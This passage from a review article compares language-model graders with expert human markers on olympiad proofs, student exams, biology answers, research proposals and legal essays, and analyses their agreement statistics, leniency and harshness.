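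The same paper also tests graders on single proofs with IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-scored proofs of the advanced problems. The proofs are split roughly equally among four categories: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The grader assigns each proof to a category, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models tested, was right on 54.0% of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 44.3%, although its grades produced the correlations of 0.96 and 0.93.

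Luong and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on individual proofs, and the graders in IMO-GradingBench had only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or guidelines. Both conditions differ between the two results, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

The mix of proofs also differs. About half of IMO-GradingBench consists of almost correct and partial proofs, which are the hardest to classify and which olympiad markers see less often than clear successes and failures. On the 840 proofs, the grader most often confused incorrect with partial. This error puts a proof in the wrong category but changes its score by only one point out of seven, and it has little effect on an average. The lowest average error on IMO-GradingBench was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points. Even a perfect grader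 would have an average error of 3.9%, because its four categories convert only to 7, 6, 1 and 0, while the experts could use any whole number.

The 0.93 correlation on the advanced problems is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the experts' scores, 12 of the 14 models earned less than 25% of the points on these problems, while the other two earned 38% and 66%. A grader that scored the top two correctly but couldn't tell the other 12 apart, and so gave them all the same average score, would still have a correlation of 0.90 with the experts. The basic problems are a better test because the models' scores on them ranged from 12% to 89% without such a large gap.

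A grader whose scores correlate highly with expert scores can also be too lenient. The paper reports that its grader tended to overestimate scores, even though the prompt included instructions to mark "strictly and rigorously" and not to give 6 points to any proof with unjustified claims. Luong and colleagues used expert scores for their main results on proofs, and recommend using the grader in addition to human checking.

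### Pass or fail

Agreement on single proofs is much higher when the grader only has to pass or fail them. Most of the graders that Petrov and colleagues tried on the USAMO early in 2025 badly inflated the scores. In June, a team with several of the same members reported a more favourable result in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). They collected 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly of high-school competition problems, and had 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it mark each proof correct or incorrect.

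Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge independently makes a mistake with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The researchers then tested graders on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdict on 85.4% and o3 on 83.1%. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have reached by marking every proof incorrect. GPT-5, added in a later revision, reached 89.3%.

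The paper describes GPT-5 as on a par with human judges. Since expert-expert agreement is not a ceiling, it is fairer to compare GPT-5 with a single judge, who is right about 95% of the time. If we again assume that mistakes are independent, GPT-5's 89.3% agreement with the human verdicts implies that it is right about 94% of the time. The claim therefore holds up well for pass-or-fail verdicts on this kind of proof.

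Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the improvement over the USAMO study to newer models, clearer prompts and the simpler task. When they gave eight graders the official solution, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. This makes it somewhat less likely that missing reference material explains the poor results on IMO-GradingBench. But an official solution doesn't show which partial results earn a point, so marking guidelines could still matter when graders choose among four categories. Ma and colleagues tested official solutions and marking guidelines separately on ProofBench.

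An audit from October 2026 found even closer agreement with a much newer grader. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) studied how models' success at olympiad proofs grows with computing time, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark the proofs. The grader could award 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with a single minor defect, 5 for one with two minor defects, and 0 for anything else. A problem counted as solved if its proof scored 5 or more. A panel of IMO medallists marked 50 of the proofs without seeing the grader's scores.

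| Grader's score | Proofs | Medallists gave 0 | Medallists gave 5 | Medallists gave 6 | Medallists gave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The grader and the medallists agreed on whether the problem was solved in 48 of 50 proofs, for a kappa of 0.90. Their exact scores matched on only 30 proofs, and the grader scored the other 20 lower than the medallists did. The medallists gave full marks to 12 of the 24 proofs in which the grader found one or two minor defects.

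The 96% agreement applies to this sample, which Hasan and colleagues selected using the grader's own scores. The medallists confirmed all 36 passes, which is strong evidence that the grader's passes are reliable. They overturned 2 of the 14 fails, or 14%, but with so few fails the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 43%. This uncertainty matters most for weak solvers, because the grader fails more of their proofs. It failed 73% of the short attempts by Muse Spark 1.2, the weakest model in the study. If 14% of those fails were mistakes, the model's true success rate would be about 37% instead of 27%, and the grader would have rejected more than a quarter of its good proofs.

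### Exam answers by high-school students

All the proofs in these three studies came from AI models. In June 2026, Mao and colleagues tested graders on 224 answers that students wrote in high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and conic sections. They converted the handwriting to text and translated it into English. Each grader received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution marked with the points available at each stage.

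As a control, small language models answered the same problems in the role of a student, and experts marked those 224 answers in the same way. The proportions of low, medium and high scores were similar in the two sets.

| Grader | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
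| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

No grader matched the expert's exact score on more than 38% of the students' answers. In the study's double-marking check, two experts gave the same score 82% of the time, so a vague marking scheme can't explain most of the graders' errors. Every grader also did better on the model-written answers, although DeepSeek's drop in large errors is small enough to be due to chance.

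To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined the 64 student answers that Gemini 3 Pro had scored at least two points away from the experts. A model sorted the cases by cause, and people corrected its labels. The cases fell into three types:

- **How much an error costs (26 cases).** One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. The experts gave 2 points out of 14 because the later work used the wrong function. Gemini pointed out the error but gave credit for the method that followed, for a total of 11.
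- **Gaps in the logic (20 cases).** Another student checked the first three terms of a sequence and concluded that the whole sequence was geometric, then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noticed both problems but took off only one point for the missing general proof. It gave 10 points, and the experts gave 5.
- **Missing steps (18 cases).** A third student went straight from a + c = 6 to a = b = c = 3, citing the law of cosines. Gemini reasoned that the citation "implies this step was performed" and gave full marks. The experts gave 9 out of 14 because this and several other required steps were absent.

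None of the 64 cases fell into the researchers' fourth category, valid methods outside the marking scheme. In the first two examples, Gemini found the same error as the experts but deducted a different number of points for it.

Mao and colleagues suggest that graders struggle with students' work because human reasoning is less predictable to a language model. They converted the students' and models' errors into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and found that the models' errors formed tighter clusters. They also measured how strongly a small language model expected some part of each next step. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.33 for the models' faulty reasoning and 0.11 for the students'.

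The two sets do differ in predictability, but the study doesn't show that this difference causes the grading errors. The researchers compared the sets only as a whole and didn't report whether graders were least accurate on the least predictable student answers. The model-written answers may cluster more tightly partly because of how the control set was built. Seven models wrote the 16 answers to each problem, so several answers came from the same model, and some were written at settings that produce little variation. Sixteen students would make a wider range of mistakes. When the researchers removed the Qwen models, the difference in clustering shrank but did not disappear.

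They also tested whether untidy presentation caused the grading errors. A model rewrote 72 badly graded answers in textbook style while keeping their mathematics. Gemini's grades were still off by at least two points on 89% of them, so presentation is unlikely to be the main cause. The rewriting also lowered the predictability score from 0.11 to 0.06, even though the logic was supposed to stay the same, so the score seems to depend on wording as well as reasoning.

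The grader's instructions may more simply explain some of the leniency. The prompt ends by telling the grader to "award credit for correct mathematical reasoning even if presentation could be improved," which a grader could easily take as permission to fill in missing steps. The researchers tried a prompt that required checking each step before scoring, and another that asked the grader to first continue an unclear argument in the student's direction. Neither helped, but both kept the closing instruction, and the second also asked for the most charitable interpretation. Qwen and Gemini stayed below 40% exact agreement when given two marked answers to the same problem. None of these tests told the grader to stop giving credit after a serious error, although how much to deduct for an error was the most common of the three types of disagreement.

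### Graders harsher than teaching assistants

Language-model graders can be strict rather than lenient with student work, as Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (February 2026) found in *When LLMs Help*, a study of an undergraduate course on economics and computing. They took 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question in an assignment, which had five parts, each building on the ones before. One graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate assistant and a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini marked every answer. In this grader, two copies of o3-mini each chose a level from the rubric, and a third picked the better of the two results.

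On the quality of the solution, the two assistants chose the same level 87% of the time. The grader agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the quality of the writing, the assistants agreed with each other on 95% of answers, and the grader agreed with the graduate assistants on 82% and with the undergraduates on 79%. The gap between the assistants' agreement with each other and their agreement with the grader grew in the later parts of the question. All three agreed almost completely on the solutions to part A, but on part E the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the grader only 33%.

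The paper doesn't report an average difference in scores, so the evidence that the grader was harsh comes from individual disagreements. The assistants' disagreements with each other were often due to one of them missing an error, whereas in disagreements with the grader, it had often found a real error but assigned it a lower level than they did. The grader also took off points for skipped steps that the course allowed, and for approaches that differed from the instructor's solution, even though its prompt included an instruction, partly in capitals, that answers didn't need to match that solution.

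A preliminary test of the grader suggests the same thing. With the instructor's solution in the prompt, o3-mini agreed with the human marks for solution quality on only 52% of the long answers that contained no mistakes. If the human graders gave those answers full marks, o3-mini must have scored lower wherever it disagreed. The test covered only two long problems, and the 95% interval for the agreement rate is 30% to 73%.

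Gemini and o3-mini therefore erred in opposite directions. Both could find a mistake but penalize it differently from the human markers. In the high-school exams, the experts gave little credit for work that depended on an earlier error, and Gemini gave more. In the proof course, Mahinpei and colleagues say the assistants who marked the work often made allowances for mistakes carried over from one part to the next, while o3-mini was stricter.

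### One grader that erred in both directions

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, June 2026) found both kinds of error in a single grader, GPT-4o. The study of graph theory, the mathematics of networks, includes 11 graduate-level proof problems. Five models answered each problem twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three people with experience of grading graduate mathematics marked all 110 proofs. The researchers chose GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so that GPT-5 would not grade its own proofs.

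On GPT-5's proofs from the plain prompt, the grader's pass rate was 82% and the experts' average was 81%. The other four models show a different pattern:

| Author of the proofs | Plain prompt: grader | Plain prompt: experts | Step by step: grader | Step by step: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36% | 21% | 0% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
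| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |
| All four | 20% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

The grader passed about twice as many of these proofs as the experts did when the models answered the plain prompt, but about half as many when the models reasoned step by step. The samples are so small that one proof changes the grader's pass rate for a single model by 9 percentage points, but the problems and the grader's instructions were the same in both cases.

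Nader and colleagues attribute much of this to length. Gemini's step-by-step answers averaged 7,611 words, against 310 for GPT-5's, and even the experts had trouble finding the main argument in them. But Gemini's answers to the plain prompt were also long, averaging 3,976 words, and the grader was more lenient than the experts on those. If length is the cause, the effect must change direction somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 words. Testing that would require longer and shorter versions of the same proofs.

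The experts also disagreed with one another. They first scored each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1, and each then decided separately which proofs to count as correct. On the step-by-step proofs, the kappas between pairs of experts were 0.48, 0.52 and 0.83, while their kappas with the grader were 0.52, 0.55 and 0.64. One expert agreed more with the grader than with either colleague. On the plain-prompt proofs, the experts clearly agreed more with each other (0.57 to 0.77) than with the grader (about 0.5). The paper advises against relying on a model grader alone for graduate proofs. That is reasonable for GPT-4o, but the same figures suggest that one expert's verdict is not a very stable standard either.

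### Why graders err in different directions

The Open Proof Corpus doesn't report whether its graders' mistakes were mostly lenient or mostly harsh. The other five studies do give some evidence.

| Study | Authors of the answers | Grader | Possible scores | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | 14 AI models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0, 1, 6, 7 | Mostly lenient |
| Mao and colleagues | High-school students | Four models; errors examined for Gemini 3 Pro | Up to 14 in the examples | Lenient in the cases described |
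| Mahinpei and colleagues | Undergraduates | o3-mini | Levels in a rubric | Mostly harsh |
| Nader and colleagues | Five AI models | GPT-4o | Pass or fail | Varied with the author and prompt |
| Hasan and colleagues | Four AI models | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0, 5, 6, 7 | Harsh in every disagreement |

Whether people or models wrote the answers doesn't explain the direction of the graders' errors. Students wrote the answers in both the exam study and the proof-course study, yet the graders erred in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol also erred in opposite directions when marking olympiad proofs written by models.

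Authorship may still affect how many mistakes a grader makes. All four graders in the exam study were less accurate on students' answers. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs, but Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. A model that misses an error while writing a proof may well miss it again while grading, but this comparison can't rule out that o3's errors were harder to find. The other judges' accuracy on o3's proofs ranged from 79% for Qwen3 to 92% for Gemini, which is too wide a range to show whether they were.

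Local grading conventions fit the results of the two student studies better. The exam experts wanted students to write out every required step, while the teaching assistants accepted omissions that the course allowed. A grader with a fixed standard between the two would look lenient compared with the exam experts and harsh compared with the assistants. The clearest example is skipped steps, which Gemini 3 Pro filled in and o3-mini penalized.

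Conventions explain less about the olympiad proofs, where both groups of experts were marking to a similar standard. The scoring rules may matter more there. GPT-5.6 Sol had to take a point off for a single minor defect and give 0 to any proof with more than two minor defects or a serious gap. The medallists often deducted nothing where it took points off. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had strict instructions and still tended to score too high. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much newer model and may simply be better at finding gaps.

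These explanations remain guesses because the exam study and the proof course used different grader models, prompts, rubrics, subjects and human markers. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could have reversed the direction of the errors. To test the role of conventions, researchers could have one grader mark the same answers twice, once with a written rule that allows students to skip routine steps and once with a rule that forbids it. They could also ask the exam experts to mark the undergraduates' proofs. Neither study ran either test. The control in the exam study comes closest to an experiment because the problems and graders stayed the same, but unlike the control, the student answers had also gone through handwriting recognition and translation.

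Side-by-side scores also can't show who was right. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected two proofs that the medallists accepted, one of them with full marks. The grader may have invented a fault or found one that the medallists missed. The panel members marked separate sets of proofs, so the audit has no second human score to help decide. Luong and colleagues think their own grader may also sometimes notice details that human markers miss.

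## Side-by-side comparisons in science, research work and the professions

People marking a proof can disagree about how many points to deduct for an error, but they can usually agree on whether it is an error. Experts have more room to differ over biology answers, research proposals and legal opinions, which makes it harder to say what a grader should match. In five studies of such work from 2025 and 2026, the closest match was a grader whose scores for DNA-ordering tasks differed from an expert's by an average of about 0.2 points out of 6. The poorest results came from models predicting which research proposals experts would prefer, most of which did no better than chance.

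### Biology answers and DNA orders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, tested language-model graders on two collections of biology work. Neither collection is public, because the content could be misused. BioTAQ has 48 open-ended questions about engineering bacteria, with answers from a small language model, Mistral-7B. Three biologists with doctorates scored each answer against a list of 1 to 22 required points, and the researchers averaged the three scores. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. One biologist scored each log from 0 to 6.

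The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: the full and mini versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they cost more and their results are harder to reproduce. In the simplest setup, a grader received the experts' rubric, the question and the answer in one prompt, and returned a score. GPT-4.1 did best, with a mean absolute error of 12.0% of the scale on BioTAQ and 3.8% on TwistDNA.

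The TwistDNA figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader can seemingly get a fairly low error on this task without reading the logs. When the researchers also tried software that rewrites a grader's prompt automatically, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 18.8%. That would be unlikely if they were reading the logs, so they probably gave every log the same score. If so, a grader that ignores the logs is off by only 1.1 points out of 6. GPT-4.1's error of 0.2 points is still much smaller.

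For BioTAQ, three research assistants graded all 48 answers with the same rubric. None had studied biology beyond the introductory college level. Their average error was 18.7%. In a simple regression on three runs of GPT-4.1, the model's error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. When the regression included a separate term for each grader, the difference fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

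Because each grader is either a person or a model, giving every grader its own term means the regression compares GPT-4.1 with one particular assistant, apparently one with an average error of 13.7%. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than the average assistant and roughly level with a good one.

Beating research assistants doesn't show that a grader can replace a biologist. The natural test is whether the grader's scores are as close to the biologists' scores as one biologist's are to the other two's, and BioTAQ has the data for this because three biologists scored every answer. The answers also came from a weak model, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a current model's.

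### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The graders had no list of what a good proposal should contain. Such a list is much harder to write for a research idea than for the answers the biologists assessed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well on tests but fails against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

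Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark therefore includes only 92 clear pairs, in which one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice on 77% of these pairs.

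Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, and none of the others was clearly different from chance. It was also the only model that improved consistently with more reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of good judgement on its own. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. The breakdown by type of pair is more informative. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would rarely produce either result, but some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so all these figures are less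 certain than their sample sizes suggest.

A mismatch in criteria could explain this pattern. The rubric told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, the question seemed to drive 42% of the models' written justifications, compared with 5% for other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

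Readers of the online post about *TASTE* questioned whether the comparison with people was fair, because the researchers could talk to a colleague before settling on their scores and the models had no such discussion. The post's author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 couldn't search the web, so both the researchers and the model may have performed below their best.

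The 77% could be too high because it leaves out ties, and so covers only 85 of the pairs. It could also be too low because it compares scores that often came from two different people, one for each proposal, and people use a five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 53% cannot replace either figure because it includes all the unclear cases that the benchmark removed.

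Recordings of the discussions show why even experienced people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In another 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. A grader can't resolve the last two kinds of disagreement by reading more carefully.

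Other researchers have built larger or more detailed tests of the same skill. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This gives far more data than ten researchers can, but conference reviewers see a finished paper with results, while the grader sees only a plan. A sound plan can therefore get a low score because the experiment was run badly. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) has four models score 70 proposals on six aspects, and compares the models' agreement with a human panel to each reviewer's agreement with that panel. The reviewers' agreement is inflated if their own scores count towards the panel's.

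### Checklists and overall judgements

Graders match experts much better on legal and financial advice, which can be as open-ended as a research proposal, when the experts first break it into small questions. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work. For each task, the professional who wrote it listed 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. A criterion had to cover one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain everything needed to check it. Some criteria describe faults, such as discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the client's question.

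To choose a grader, the researchers took answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. Two experts and three models then marked whether each answer met each criterion.

| Marker | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

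GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, which is best read as a tie. The method came from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues report higher macro F1 in their study than in HealthBench, both between graders and experts and between experts.

The checklist removes the hardest part of the grader's job. A researcher comparing two safety proposals must decide whether a technique will work and how much its novelty should count. A PRBench grader only has to decide whether an answer mentions, say, a particular filing deadline, because the lawyer who wrote the rubric has already decided how much that matters. Checklists can also suit research work when the goal is known in advance. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that asks AI agents to replicate published AI research, uses detailed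 rubrics, and the published paper defines what the agent should produce.

This also means the kappa of 0.60 leaves out some of the disagreement between professionals. Two lawyers who agree on whether an answer meets a criterion may disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, or whether it should be worth 3 points or 9. In a separate check, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But accepting someone else's criteria is easier than independently writing the same ones, and the check doesn't show whether two experts would give an answer similar total scores if each wrote their own rubric.

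The RAND experiments show that splitting a rubric into pieces doesn't improve agreement by itself. Dev and colleagues gave graders the whole rubric in one prompt. They also had graders check one required item at a time and then added up the results. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | BioTAQ: one prompt | BioTAQ: item by item | TwistDNA: one prompt | TwistDNA: item by item |
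|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On BioTAQ, grading one item at a time helped the smaller models, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly hurt the larger ones. The researchers suggest that small models have trouble handling many requirements at once. On TwistDNA, all five models did worse when grading one item at a time. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but they provide no evidence that a capable grader needs the list split into separate items.

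Results were worse when a model wrote the sub-criteria. The researchers had o4-mini turn general rubrics into weighted sub-criteria and tested them on school essays and on HarmBench, a set of chatbot responses to harmful requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. On the essays, GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The original HarmBench rubric required a fairly simple judgement, so dividing it into nine parts may have introduced considerations that the human markers never used.

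These results suggest that checklists help when an expert has decided what to check, and that the number of items matters much less. Comparing PRBench with *TASTE* can't prove this, because the two studies differ in subject, graders, experts and measure of agreement. A better test would have safety researchers write yes-or-no criteria for the same proposals and see whether both people and models agreed more often.

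### Matching experts who agree only moderately

A grader that matches expert-expert agreement can still contradict both experts fairly often. Suppose two experts mark 100 criteria, each finds about half of them met, and they agree on 80. Their kappa is 0.60, about the same as in PRBench. On the 20 criteria where they disagree, any yes-or-no verdict matches exactly one of them, so a grader averages 10 matches with each. To agree with each expert on 80 criteria overall, it must also match them on 70 of the 80 where they agree, which leaves 10 where it contradicts both.

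A grader that always accepted the experts' shared verdicts would agree with each expert on 90 criteria, giving a kappa of 0.80. But a third expert of the same quality, making independent mistakes, would also reject about 10 of the shared verdicts. So a tie with the experts is a reasonable argument for using the grader in place of one of them. It doesn't show that the grader's verdicts are correct, or that its 10 rejections are as harmless as an expert's. If those rejections all raise the score, or all concern legal accuracy, they could change which AI system scores higher. Reporting the grader's accuracy separately for the criteria where the experts agree would make such errors easier to find.

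Expert disagreement can be much larger when the marks cover a whole answer. In one study of German law exams, 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' papers, and the highest and lowest marks for a paper differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason to compare language-model graders with the spread of human marks instead of a single correct mark.

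One test used 45 solutions to German legal cases. Unaided people wrote 15, people using AI wrote 15, and AI models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution without knowing who wrote it. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and the same rubric as the reviewers. The rubric covered ten aspects, such as finding the relevant issues and applying the law to the facts, and totalled 100 points, with 50 needed to pass.

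The grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. Its scores differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points, but overall they were neither much too high nor much too low. The three reviewers' highest and lowest marks were 23.9 points apart on average. If their marks are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer's mark would typically be about 13 points from the average of the first three. By that rough estimate, the grader was slightly closer to the panel than another reviewer would have been.

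This is a good result for a grader meant to replace one reviewer. It is less useful as evidence about a particular solution, because a single reviewer's mark is not very reliable either. The reviewers' average mark had an intraclass correlation of 0.84, which implies about 0.64 for one reviewer.

The grader also agreed less with reviewers on solutions written by AI models, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.76 on human-written solutions. In the alternative annotator test, GPT-5.4-mini did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones. Five other graders also did worse on the model-written solutions. With so few reviewers and solutions, even the result on human-written solutions is tentative, with a 95% interval of 15% to 95% of reviewers.

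Mao and colleagues found the reverse in their high-school exam study, where graders were more accurate on model-written answers. The reason for the reversal isn't clear. Nagl and colleagues found that their grader diverged from reviewers mostly on presentation, and on results that a solution reached by a different route from the reference solution. The difference in accuracy matters for the benchmark whatever its cause, because the benchmark uses the grader mainly to score model-written solutions. Six graders ranked the 12 AI systems in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 against the main grader. This suggests that the choice of grader has little effect on the ranking, but all six could still share the same errors.

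### One regulation, two readings

Experts can also disagree because the rules allow more than one reading. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of this in a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 models scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All of them had the question, the official grading regulation and a reference solution.

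On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as three leading models did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for each group. On the third, about a company director's authority to bind the company, alpha was 0.68 for the models and −0.34 for the examiners. In three answers to that question, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive rule, the section that protects outsiders who act in good faith.

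The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. It doesn't specify which scores apply when a decisive citation is missing.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

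Every grader noticed the missing section, and the three models mentioned it in all nine of their explanations. The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct and disagreed only about how serious the omission was. With a pass mark of 5, all three answers fail under examiner A and pass under every other grader in the table.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average score of 5 or more, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as agreement with examiners B and C. Three gave averages between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to examiner A, and its scores were not consistently within A's range.

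Saying that the three leading models sided with the majority slightly overstates their agreement. They averaged about 6 on the contested answers, while examiners B and C averaged 6.9 and the whole panel averaged 5.1. On the first answer, all three models rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that matches no examiner's score. The finding that no model adopted the strict reading is better supported, although it rests on three answers and one strict examiner. With so little data, it is hard to tell whether that examiner held a coherent minority view or was just a severe marker.

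High agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they agree with people. On another of the 15 answers, the examiners gave 5, 6 and 6, while the three models gave 7.5, 8 and 9. Adding more models of the same kind would make the average steadier without bringing it closer to the examiners' scores.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that researchers usually select the grader that agrees best with a panel of experts. On the contested answers, this favours whichever reading most of the panel holds. A panel with two examiners like A would need a strict grader, and none of these 26 models graded strictly under the regulation as written.

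## Experiments on the grader's model and reference material

The studies so far compare finished graders, each with its own model, prompt and reference material, so they can't show which of these caused a good or bad result. An experiment can isolate the cause by keeping the answers and expert scores fixed and changing one part of the grader at a time. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. On olympiad proofs, the choice of model changed the average error by more than a point out of seven, and a marking scheme halved some models' errors. On national exam questions, neither the model nor the marking criteria made a measurable difference once the grader had the official answer.

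### Six models and four sets of material

The olympiad experiment uses ProofBench, a set of 435 expert-scored proofs that Ma and colleagues published in October 2025. The proofs cover 145 problems from six contests between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. Each problem has one proof each from OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Six models graded the proofs under four conditions: with only general guidelines, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. The table shows each grader's mean absolute error in points, with its leniency in brackets.

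| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
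| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

With both a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3's error fell from 1.68 to 0.96 points and its leniency from 0.92 to about zero. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Averaged over the six models, the reference solution alone cut the error from 2.21 to 1.88 points, while the marking scheme alone cut it to 1.26. DeepSeek-R1 hardly benefited from the reference solution, but the marking scheme more than halved its error.

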